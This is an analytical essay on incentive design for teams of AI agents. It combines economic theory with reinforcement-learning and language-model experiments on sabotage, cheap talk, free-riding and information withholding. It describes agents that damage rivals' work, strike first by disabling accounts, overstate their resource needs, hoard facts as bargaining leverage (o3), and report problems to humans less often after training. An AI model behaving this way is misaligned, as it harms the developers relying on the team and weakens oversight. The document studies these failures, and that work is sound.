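A developer who can't measure each agent's contribution may still be able to tell which agent did better. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* shows that, for risk-neutral workers, prizes based on rank can lead to the same efficient effort as pay based on individual output. Suppose two agents have the same costs as before, luck affects the comparison, and each unit by which an agent is ahead adds 25 percentage points to its chance of winning. If the winner gets 4 more than the loser, a unit of effort is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the agent, which is also what it adds to output. Both agents choose an effort of 1, and the surplus is 1.

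Now suppose each agent can also damage the other's work, and a unit of damage improves an agent's lead as much as a unit of its own effort. Damage of s costs 3s²/2, three times the cost of the same amount of effort. Each agent still chooses an effort of 1, but it also does damage of 1/3, the point at which a little more damage would cost as much as it gains. The team's output falls from 2 to 4/3, and the agents' combined costs rise to 4/3, which leaves no surplus.

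Lazear (1989) concluded in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when rewards depend on comparisons among workers, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behavior, and that some narrowing of the gap is efficient. In the example, cutting the prize from 4 to 2 halves both effort and damage and raises the surplus from 0 to 1/3. If the agents could not damage each other's work, the same cut would lower the surplus from 1 to 0.75. The best prize therefore depends on how easily the agents can damage each other's work, which is usually possible when they share a repository.

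In *Sabotage in Contests*, a 2015 review of the economic research, Chowdhury and Gürtler noted that most sabotage is aimed at the strongest contestant. In a team of agents, that would be the one whose work the developer needs most. They also noted that the mere possibility of sabotage makes contestants put less effort into productive work.

Rank carries useful information. If the test server was down all afternoon, both agents' scores will be low, and comparing them removes the effect of the outage. Holmstrom argued that this is the only merit of relative evaluation, and that "competition per se is worthless". A developer can get the same information at less risk by comparing agents that work on separate copies of the code.

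An AI agent can respond to rank without a salary, but only if its training or prompt makes winning one of the goals it acts on. Some human motives may have no counterpart in AI agents. For example, in a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), people appeared to use sabotage partly to punish the principal who had set their pay. However, the tournament model predicts sabotage even without resentment.

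### Facts that are worth more in private

An agent can also hold a rival back by saying nothing. Suppose agents A and B each finish 5 tasks, and A then finds a workaround that lets an agent finish 8. Whether A should tell B depends on what its score counts:

| A's score | If A keeps the workaround | If A shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished by the team | 13 | 16 |
| Tasks finished by A | 8 | 8 |
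| Tasks finished by A, plus a bonus of 4 for finishing more than B (2 for a tie) | 12 | 10 |

If A is rewarded on the team's score, it gains by sharing the workaround. If it is rewarded only on its own score, it is indifferent, like the agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, and if writing the message took even a little effort, A would not send it. The bonus gives A a reason to withhold the workaround, which loses the team three tasks.

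A team often needs both information and effort from the same members. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses the example of professional cycling, where some riders exhaust themselves to support a teammate. Each rider knows best how fit he is on a given day of a three-week race. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that, on a day when he was strong, his managers had the team support a contender for the overall title who was unwell. Asking the riders may not help, because a rider who wants the team's support has a reason to claim that he feels well.

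Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. For example, a worker agent might ask a scheduler for a share of a computing budget. The worker knows the share t that its subtask needs, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The scheduler wants to grant exactly t. The worker wants t + b, perhaps because more computing would improve its own score. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the grant and the amount it wants. Economists call the worker's messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't add to its loss and the scheduler can't check them.

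The worker can't credibly report its exact need, because it would overstate the figure by b if the scheduler believed it. It may still be able to send a cruder message, "low" if its need is below some cutoff c and "high" otherwise. The scheduler then grants the average need in each range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". For the worker to have no reason to lie, it must like the two grants equally when it needs exactly c. The amount it wants at that point, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the grants, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

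If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the grants are 0.15 and 0.65. A worker that needs 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. A worker that needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "low". These two messages reduce the scheduler's average squared error by 63%, compared with no communication. When b reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero and the scheduler learns nothing from the worker's messages. The cutoff formula in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) implies that the worker can use up to three distinct messages if b is 0.05 and up to seven if b is 0.01.

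Crawford and Sobel proved that the equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions, so a message reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Similar interests make informative messages possible but don't guarantee them, because there is always another equilibrium in which the scheduler ignores every message and the worker has no reason to make its messages informative.

Whether a worker reports truthfully also depends on which values its need can take. If the need can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, a worker with a bias of up to 1/8 will report truthfully, because even the smallest exaggeration would overshoot what it wants by at least as much as the truth falls short. In Wolitzky's version of this example, the bias is 3/16, so a worker that needs nothing does better to claim 1/4, which is closer than 0 to the amount it wants.

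A listener learns nothing from a speaker who wants the same response whatever the truth is. Sobel (2007) observes in *Cheap Talk* that this rules out cheap talk about quality. If a coding agent wants its change merged whether or not it is good, a reviewer learns nothing from the agent's report that the change is ready. The agent may still be able to make a credible comparison. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who wants to sell one of two goods tells the buyer which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an agent with two alternative fixes has no reason to lie about which is better if it wants one merged and doesn't care which. This honesty may not last if the agent slightly prefers one fix for reasons of its own.

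Evidence works better than talk. Suppose the worker could prove that its subtask needs at least a certain amount, for instance by attaching a log. A worker with the highest need would do so. The scheduler would then assume that any worker without such proof needed less, so the worker with the next highest need would also prove its need, and so on. Sobel shows that full disclosure is the only possible outcome. This is encouraging for software agents, which can often attach a test result or a reproducible command to their reports.

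The cheap-talk argument requires agents to have different goals, and a bias toward one's own subtask is enough. Its assumptions about how agents behave are less certain to hold for language models. Developers train these models to be honest, which may act like a penalty for lying. Sobel describes theoretical models in which even a tiny penalty of this kind tends to rule out the equilibria in which talk is useless. The scheduler in the theory also always allows for the worker's bias, but a language model in that role may take every request at face value and so grant each worker b too much.

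### Why the agents don't simply make a deal

In all of these situations, the agents could gain by making a deal. For instance, two agents on the test server earn 11.1 each but could earn 12.5 each if both sent less. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to make such deals. Since war is costly, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

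In Fearon's illustration, two players can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both players therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon argued that rational opponents could still fail to agree on such a split, mainly because they have private information or cannot make binding promises. AI Safety Book applies this analysis to AI agents.

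Fearon was less convinced that some disputes can't be divided, because the parties can draw lots or take turns. He notes that mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, which is much like flipping a coin to choose between the two migration plans.

Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose player A can make one offer, and doesn't know whether a fight would cost player B $5 or $40. Both are equally likely, and a fight would cost A $20. If the cost to B is $5, fighting is worth $45 to B, and if it's $40, only $10. A can offer $45, which B always accepts, and keep $55. Or it can offer $10. Half of the time B accepts and A keeps $90, and the other half they fight, which is worth $30 to A. This averages $60, so A makes the low offer, even though it has a 50% chance of leading to a fight.

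Asking B about its costs doesn't help, because B would say $5 in either case. Similarly, when Russia told Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Sometimes one side could prove its claim, but doing so would give away its advantage. Fearon argues that before the war of 1904, Japan could not show Russia how strong its position was without revealing how it planned to win. An agent that has found a faster method faces a similar problem if it can prove this only by showing the method to a rival.

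Two agents can fail to reach a deal because neither can commit to keeping it, even when neither has private information. If the two agents on the test server promise to send 2.5 units each, either one can still gain by sending 3.75, and both know it. The problem is worse when the first to attack has an advantage. If whoever strikes first has a 90% chance of winning the $100, a first strike is worth $70 to each player, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Repeated dealings don't help them, since the loser isn't there for the next round. Agents that can disable each other's accounts, as in Anthropic's backend migration, face a similar temptation to strike first.

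A coming shift in power can have the same effect. Fearon shows that a declining state may attack because it can't rely on a rising state to keep to today's terms after growing stronger. By the same logic, an agent might rush its changes into the main version before a teammate gains control over what gets merged.

Unlike Fearon's states, AI agents can have a higher authority that enforces their deals. A developer can make the server limit each agent to 2.5 units, or require both agents to open their logs. But when the agents work for different users, nobody may have authority over all of them. These agents also often meet only once, or keep no memory of earlier meetings, so one that breaks a deal may face no consequences later.

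Agents may also have less to gain from a deal. If a fight costs each side $20, the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting is $40 wide, from $30 to $70. If it costs each side $1, the range is only $2 wide. An agent can lose that little by reverting a teammate's change if its operative objective leaves out the cost of computing, though the developer still pays for the computing.

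## Experiments: agents trained by reinforcement learning

Game theory shows what agents would do if they responded well to their payoffs, but trained agents have to discover by trial and error which behavior earns reward.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. When several agents learn at once, each usually treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing as the others adjust their own policies. A coding agent might learn early on that sending bug reports is useless, because its partner still acts almost at random and ignores them. By the time the partner has learned to use bug reports, the first agent may have stopped sending them. *MAPoRL* (2025) derives a similar effect for language models. The best strategy with a partner that seldom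 collaborates is to work alone, so a model trained with such a partner learns not to collaborate.

### Apples and wolves

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks up, and the apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward directly. Much like Claus and Boutilier's simpler learners, each agent estimated the value of each action, in this case with a neural network called a deep Q-network.

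Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps under a range of conditions. The agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back more slowly or a hit removed the rival for longer. An agent that removes its rival has all the apples to itself for a time, but it gains little from this if apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them.

The researchers then matched peaceful agents from the easy conditions against aggressive agents from the harsh ones and averaged their scores. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, like the review game. An agent did better by attacking a peaceful rival than by leaving it alone. Against an aggressive rival, an agent that never fired scored lowest, because it never had the apples to itself.

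The conflict came from the reward, because Leibo and colleagues rewarded each agent for the apples it collected itself and gave the pair no team objective. If both agents had been rewarded for the total number of apples, hitting the other would have removed a collector and gained nothing. The Gathering experiment therefore shows that individual rewards and a scarce resource can be enough to produce aggression, even when nobody rewards or requests it. It is not evidence that agents with a shared reward attack each other.

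In the same researchers' second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents learned to hunt together more often when the extra reward for being there together was larger or the radius was wider. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

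Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by what is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, so a larger network helps an agent fight. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone, so a larger network helps an agent cooperate. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

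### Changing only the reward in Pong

Two years earlier, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained pairs of agents to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. A player that missed the ball always lost 1. The researchers varied what the other player received, from +1, as in the ordinary game, to −1. At +1 the game is zero-sum. At −1 it is a common-payoff game, because both players lose 1 whoever misses. Ten test games at each setting gave these averages:

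| Reward for getting the ball past the opponent | Paddle hits per point | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 393 |

The learning method was the same throughout, so the change in reward turned opponents into partners. But their behaviour did not shift gradually. At −0.5, both players already did better the longer the ball stayed in play, yet their rallies were shorter than those of outright opponents. Even at −1, the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543 hits, because the agents only sometimes found a way to keep the ball going almost indefinitely, by moving to the top edge of the screen and passing it straight across.

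The cooperative players also learned not to serve. A player waits about 400 frames if it serves only through the occasional random action that the experimenters built in. Since these agents could only lose points, delaying the serve protected their score. The common reward removed the conflict between the players, but it led them to avoid losing points, which wasn't quite the same as playing long rallies.

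### Local rewards and team rewards

If individual pay causes conflict, an obvious remedy is a team reward, but credit assignment then gets harder as the team grows.

Suppose ten agents each earn a score that varies by luck from round to round, with a standard deviation of 1. One of them tries a new action that raises its own score by 0.5 on average. Under a local reward, it has to detect that improvement against a standard deviation of 1. Under a team reward equal to the sum of the ten scores, the improvement is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, if each agent's luck is independent. The agent therefore needs about ten times as many rounds as under the local reward to learn that the action helps, and with a hundred agents it would need about a hundred times as many.

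*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma between local and team rewards. Agents learn faster from local rewards, especially in large groups, but can end up with a poor joint policy. Team rewards encourage cooperation but become noisier as the number of agents grows.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured this noise in teams of small language models. Each agent answered a school math problem, a program called a router chose one answer, and only that answer received a grade. For one agent role, they compared the team reward with an estimate of what the agent had added. Before training, the team reward gave noisier updates than the estimate did, by a factor of about 2.4 with three agents, 7 with six and 11 with nine.

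Ben-Gal and Tong's main example of a local reward is one that rewards only the agent whose answer the router picks. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise. If both answers are right, agent 1's average reward is 0.8, though the team would do just as well without agent 1. Agent 1 therefore learns to get picked, whether or not its answer is better than the alternative. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that this shifts an agent's training away from the team objective by exactly the reward the agent takes from its competitors. In eight small simulated systems whose updates they could calculate exactly, rewarding only the chosen agent always led to a worse result than the team reward.

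The same local reward doesn't cause this harm when agents can't take reward from one another. In a training test with nine agents, the router picked agents at random, so no agent could improve its chance of being picked. The local reward gave a better average result than the team reward at all five learning rates that Ben-Gal and Tong tried.

A team reward can also produce "lazy agents", which contribute little while their teammates earn the reward for them. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) point out in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* that a lazy agent has little reason to improve, and that a diligent agent may get a low reward for a good action because a lazy teammate spoiled the result. This resembles the slacking in Holmstrom's teams, although a learning agent may become lazy merely because it can't tell which of its actions matter.

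### Traffic on a network

Mao and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on simulated computer networks. Each learning agent was a router, a device that forwards data, and decided how to split its traffic among several paths. The team's objective was to minimize the load on the network's busiest link.

Under the team reward, every agent received 1 minus the load on that busiest link. One local reward counted only the links attached to the agent's own router, and another counted all the links its traffic could reach. Mixed rewards added a local reward to the team reward. Adaptive rewards started the same way, but the local part gradually faded during training. Mao and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of three networks, and the table adds up the runs in which learning converged:

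| Reward | Converged runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Team | 7 |
| Local, attached links | 12 |
| Local, reachable links | 12 |
| Mixed, attached links | 16 |
| Mixed, reachable links | 20 |
| Adaptive, attached links | 20 |
| Adaptive, reachable links | 23 |

The gap between 7 and 12 could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that local rewards beat team rewards. The gap between 7 and 23 is much harder to attribute to chance. On the most complex network, the busiest link's load averaged 65% of capacity with the best adaptive reward, compared with 80% with the team reward. Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and the adaptive rewards needed extra tuning. The mixed rewards did better than local or team rewards alone and needed no extra tuning.

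In most of the failures under the first local reward, the busiest or least busy link was one of two leading out of a router that wasn't learning. The nearest learning agent could affect the load on those links, but its reward ignored them. This is an externality like the slowdown on the shared test server, except that the routers were harming links they couldn't observe.

### When full sharing isn't best

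Local and team rewards can also be blended permanently. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent a "credo", a set of three weights that add up to 1. The agent's reward is

ψ × (its own reward) + φ × (its team's average) + ω × (everyone's average).

They tested 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, a game in which six agents, here in three teams of two, pick apples worth 1 each. Apples grow only if some agents spend time clearing waste from a river, which earns nothing directly. The blending moves reward among the agents but doesn't change its total, so the averages are comparable:

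| Own reward (ψ) | Team of two (φ) | All six (ω) | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Entirely self-interested agents had the worst result of all 21 combinations. But agents that kept 20% of their own reward and shared the rest did 33% better than agents that shared everything. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples, while with 20% self-interest, two cleaned and four picked.

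The weights may explain this. Under full sharing, an agent receives 1/6 for an apple whether it or another agent picks it. With 20% self-interest, an apple is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 to the agent that picks it and 0.13 to each of the others. So an agent that tries picking gets a clearer signal that picking was useful, while the cleaners still receive enough from others' apples to keep cleaning.

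The loss under full sharing came from miscoordination. All six agents had the same payoff and would have gained from a better division of labor, but they learned a worse one. Some self-interest helped by making the reward easier to learn from, but too much brought back the conflict. In the last row of the table, one agent tried to pick apples while relying on another team's cleaning, and the agents together did less than two agents' worth of cleaning.

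Sharing within pairs worked almost as well as the best blend because two of the pairs each learned to keep one agent at the river. The agents didn't need to share a payoff across the whole group. In a separate experiment, Radke and colleagues put 25 agents in five teams and had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperating took 1 from an agent's reward and added 5 to its partner's. The agents shared rewards only within their teams and could see which team a partner belonged to, so the best policy was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. But almost all of them learned to cooperate with everyone. Radke and colleagues suggest that the strong positive feedback from teammates led agents to cooperate with other partners too.

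### Two cooks and one pot

How credit is allocated matters most when one agent's work depends on another's. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained two cooks separated by a counter in a version of the video game Overcooked. One cook has the ingredients and has to pass them across to the other, who can reach the pot. Delivering a correct soup, made with three onions, earns a reward of 20, which the cooks always split equally.

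The agents learned nothing when rewarded only for a correct soup, and their final score was zero. A correct soup takes so many steps that untrained agents almost never make one, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. In this case, the agents received 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it was useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

When the cooks shared these smaller rewards equally, they averaged 65.6 points per game, or about three correct soups. When each reward went only to the cook who performed the action, they averaged 0.4, or about one correct soup every 50 games. The drop was 65.2 points (95% confidence interval 40.9 to 91.6). The rewards had the same total value in both cases and differed only in who received them.

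Urgun and Gungor repeated the comparison with a better reward that a language model had helped write. For each useful ingredient put in the pot, this reward originally gave 4.5 to the cook at the pot and 1.5 to the supplier. When the cook at the pot got all 6, the supplier stopped supplying. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game, and the score fell by 67.7 points, again to 0.4.

The supplier would still have earned 10 from every correct soup, so its reward hadn't made cooperation a bad choice in the long run. But the supplier was no longer rewarded for the steps that lead to a soup, and it rarely experienced the result. The cook at the pot could earn reward from bad soup, because the original rewards gave 5 for picking up any cooked soup, even one that was worthless on delivery. In a separate set of 150 test games with those rewards, the cooks delivered 407 soups, all of them wrong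 and 386 of them made with a single onion.

The two comparisons used only five training runs each, but the score fell in every run. The effect depends on each agent learning from its own reward. If every agent instead receives the sum of all the rewards, moving credit from one agent to another doesn't change what any of them receives.

### Lazy language models

Developers now train teams of language models in similar ways, often with a single reward for the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several such methods and notes that one doesn't directly address free-riding. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that even an agent that contributed little or did harm receives the same signal as its partner.

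*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent became lazy in a team of two trained to solve math problems. One agent planned and checked the work, and the other was supposed to do the reasoning. As training went on, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or merely summarized what the planner had written. The researchers measured influence by hiding a step from the model and checking how much the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. On a standard set of 500 math problems, the team scored 74.4% after training, slightly below its 75.0% before.

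Part of the cause was a formula in the training method that divided each conversation's effect on training by its number of turns, to avoid favoring long conversations. Other things being equal, each turn in a two-turn conversation therefore counted twice as much as each turn in a four-turn conversation. Conversations in which the reasoning agent did nothing tended to be short, so training reinforced them more strongly. Unlike Holmstrom's workers, this agent became lazy even though its reward included no penalty for effort. This suggests that developers should check the training method before they blame the incentives.

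Telling the reasoning agent not to give trivial answers raised the score only to 75.6%. Zhang and colleagues then removed the division, rewarded steps that influenced what followed, and let the reasoning agent discard earlier work and start again. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score across seven sets of math problems rose from 52.0% to 58.4%. A single agent trained in the ordinary way scored 55.1%, higher than the original team.

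Agents trained together can also learn to stay silent as a convention. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a crew had to identify an impostor through discussion. When all the crew members trained at the same time, they sometimes learned to output blank lines on their turns, so that only the impostor spoke, and to vote out whoever had spoken. This worked as long as every crew member followed the convention, but it defeated the purpose of teaching the models to discuss. The researchers stopped it by keeping one crew member fixed while the others learned, so that that member didn't adopt the convention.

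Rewarding language models individually creates the kind of conflict that theory predicts. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four small models that could send messages whenever they chose. In one task, each agent held a private number, and at least one agent had to submit the full list in order. The groups were trained with either a team reward, which every agent received if any of them succeeded, or an individual reward, which each agent received only for its own success. Both rewards shrank as the agents generated more text, so under the individual reward, an agent that sent its number reduced its own reward and helped only the others. Jha and colleagues found that individual rewards created a social dilemma and undermined cooperation, while groups with the team reward learned to exchange what they knew.

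Jha and colleagues rewarded the agents as a team and didn't need to identify which ones deserved credit. For each problem, they ran eight separate teams and reinforced everything the better teams had done. A useless message might be reinforced in one successful team, but over many comparisons, training favors behavior that is more common in successful teams than in failed ones.

A shared reward can work with larger models too. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all with one collective reward and no estimate of individual contributions. During training, the average score on 16 tests outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the agents changed how they divided up their tasks. These runs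 had a time limit, so an idle teammate hurt the group. A team reward therefore does not always produce lazy agents. Using a team helped less than it first appears, because a single agent that could generate as much text recovered about four-fifths of the benefit.

In two of three test scenarios about oversight, the agents that Zarov and colleagues trained with a collective reward became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on, although they still refused almost all harmful requests. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested that explanation.

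### From small agents to larger systems

Because Urgun and Gungor used small agents, they could move credit from one cook to another without changing anything else, which is rarely possible in a company's working system. Experiments by Jha and colleagues suggest that the basic effect of individual reward carries over to language models. The size of such effects is unlikely to carry over, because it depends on the game and the learning method, and is often estimated from only a handful of training runs.

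These experiments also don't show whether more capable agents will generally be more or less cooperative. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in one of Leibo and colleagues' games and more cooperative in the other. For a team of coding agents, the effect may depend on whether coordinating with a teammate is harder than getting in its way. Reverting a teammate's change takes one command, while merging two changes properly takes some understanding of both. If that is typical, greater ability might help cooperation more than conflict, but this is a guess based on two simple games.

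Most deployed language-model agents also differ from these learners in that they weren't trained together and receive no reward while they work. They act on their instructions and on habits from earlier training, whereas the agents in Gathering had no instructions and learned only from the reward for the apples they collected.

Larger teams can also fail for reasons that barely affect small ones. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation for the task with private numbers. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded 90% of the time, an agent in a team of four, which needs three messages, has the full list 73% of the time. An agent in a team of sixteen needs fifteen messages and has the full list only 21% of the time, even if every agent's goal is for the team to succeed.

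## Experiments: language-model agents told to maximize a group result

Developers usually direct language-model agents through instructions, and hope that telling each agent to maximize the group's result will make them behave like a team. Yadav and colleagues tested this under very favorable conditions, in which every agent had the same instruction and helping a teammate had no downside for the helper. Some groups still completed less than a fifth of the work they could have done.

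### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten copies of one model played the staff of a fictional company. The researchers divided a hundred facts, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four facts drawn at random. An agent with ten facts lacked 3.6 of the four on average and had to ask its colleagues for them. Each finished task earned $10,000 in simulated revenue, and a new task replaced it.

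The game lasted 20 rounds, and every agent took one turn per round. On its turn, an agent could request facts, send facts and submit tasks as often as it liked. A public directory showed which facts each agent held. An agent that sent a fact kept its own copy. Agents could also send a false value, which halved the revenue from any task that used it, and only the recipient bore that loss.

The best policy is to ask for every missing fact, answer every request, and submit a task as soon as all four of its facts are available. An agent asks in one round, its colleagues answer during their own turns, and it submits in the next round. Each task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 10 × 2 × (20/2) = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because facts spread as the game went on and agents had less to ask for. Yadav and colleagues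 use 204 as the ceiling for perfect play.

The researchers use the term "instruction-utility gap" for the difference between an agent's own payoff and the group revenue it was told to maximize. The gap is mild because a selfish agent gains nothing directly by withholding a fact, so even a weak tendency to follow the instruction should lead it to send the fact.

### Eight models

Yadav and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models. They also had a program handle one side of the exchange at a time, either requesting every missing fact for the agents or truthfully answering every request. The first three columns below give completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling. The last two describe the unaided game. A task is "ready" when the agent holds all four facts.

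| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Answers automated | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 66% | 68% |
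| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% | 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than 100% of requests because the measure includes facts that agents sent without being asked.

Automating the requests is meant to isolate cooperation. Yadav and colleagues argue that if the program requests everything, any shortfall must come from agents that withhold facts, send them late or falsify them. Automating the answers is meant to isolate competence at requesting and submitting. By this reading, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were competent at this but didn't share, since they scored above 90% when the program answered for them and below 20% when it only made the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at requesting what it needed.

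OpenAI's o3 completed only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a less capable model. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and tasks completed was 0.16. The researchers conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to establish that, since a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The evidence that o3 completed fewer tasks than o3-mini is much stronger than the evidence that there is no general trend.

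When the group doubled to 20 agents, the maximum possible result also doubled, and most models reached about the same share of it as before. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, as 20 agents completed no more tasks than ten had. The paper also reports that larger groups submitted far fewer of their ready tasks. This looks like a mistake, because each model's figure for 20 agents equals its total number of tasks divided by 400, which isn't the measure used for ten agents.

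### Bargaining over free information

The prompt required each agent to explain its strategy in "private thoughts" on every turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding facts, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a fact would make "a great bargaining chip". A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent planned to answer its colleagues' requests first to build goodwill.

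Bargaining over free information can make sense for an agent that cares about its own revenue, because over 20 rounds a refusal may push a colleague into sending something useful in return, but it makes no sense for an agent that cares about total revenue. The thoughts therefore suggest that o3 was at least partly pursuing its own revenue.

Bargaining also works badly among copies of the same model. An agent that waits for replies before sending anything can do well if the other agents answer freely, but if all ten wait, nobody sends anything. The researchers only tested groups of identical models, so their results don't show how o3 would behave in a group with other models. The standoff seems to ease with time. With 30 rounds instead of 20, o3 groups completed 80 tasks instead of 34, which raised their share of the maximum from 17% to 25%, although results varied widely between runs.

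The 39% figure should be treated with some caution. The prompt required the model to write private thoughts as part of its answer, so they are not a record of what the model computed, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the thoughts may rationalize choices rather than cause them. The search was also crude, because its list of phrases includes the single word "leverage", which would flag an agent that planned to leverage its data to help a colleague. The thoughts the researchers quote are plainly about bargaining, but nobody reports checking by hand how many of the others were.

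### Was it unwillingness?

In one quoted thought, an o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Agents kept a copy of every fact they sent, but the published prompt tells them to "transfer" information and doesn't mention the copy. If an o3 agent believed it would lose a fact by sending it, withholding one that its own task needed could be a sensible way to maximize total revenue. The agent could have discovered its mistake, because facts it had sent stayed on its list. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy would show how much of the withholding came from this misunderstanding, but the published experiments don't include that test.

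The o3 agents submitted only 45% of their ready tasks. Unwillingness also can't explain this, because submitting a task raises the agent's own revenue as well as the group's, so even a selfish agent should do it at once. When the program answered all requests, o3 submitted every ready task. Perhaps the agents neglected their tasks while negotiating. Without the program, o3 groups exchanged about 1,000 messages, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro groups, and finished about a fifth as many tasks.

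The case against o3-mini is much weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the unaided game and still 76.5% when the program made the requests. If each missing fact has a 76.5% chance of arriving in a given round, and the program keeps asking until it does, four facts take about 1.9 rounds to arrive instead of 1. With another round to submit, a task takes 2.9 rounds instead of 2, so the group should reach about two-thirds of the ceiling, but it reached 17%.

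Late answers could account for some of the difference, because the response rate doesn't record when a fact was sent. But o3-mini also submitted only 61% of its ready tasks in this version, down from 95%, so automating the requests evidently disrupted more than its willingness to share. Overload is one possible cause, since at the start of the game the program's requests would have given each agent about seven facts to look up and send per turn, in an exact format. But overload isn't a complete explanation either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash faced the same requests and did far better than it had without the automation.

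The search flagged haggling language in only 0.1% of the o3-mini agents' thoughts, even though the agents completed an average of only 27 tasks in the games those thoughts came from. The language, the response to incentives and the results under automation all suggest that o3 was somewhat reluctant to share, but only the results under automation suggest this for o3-mini.

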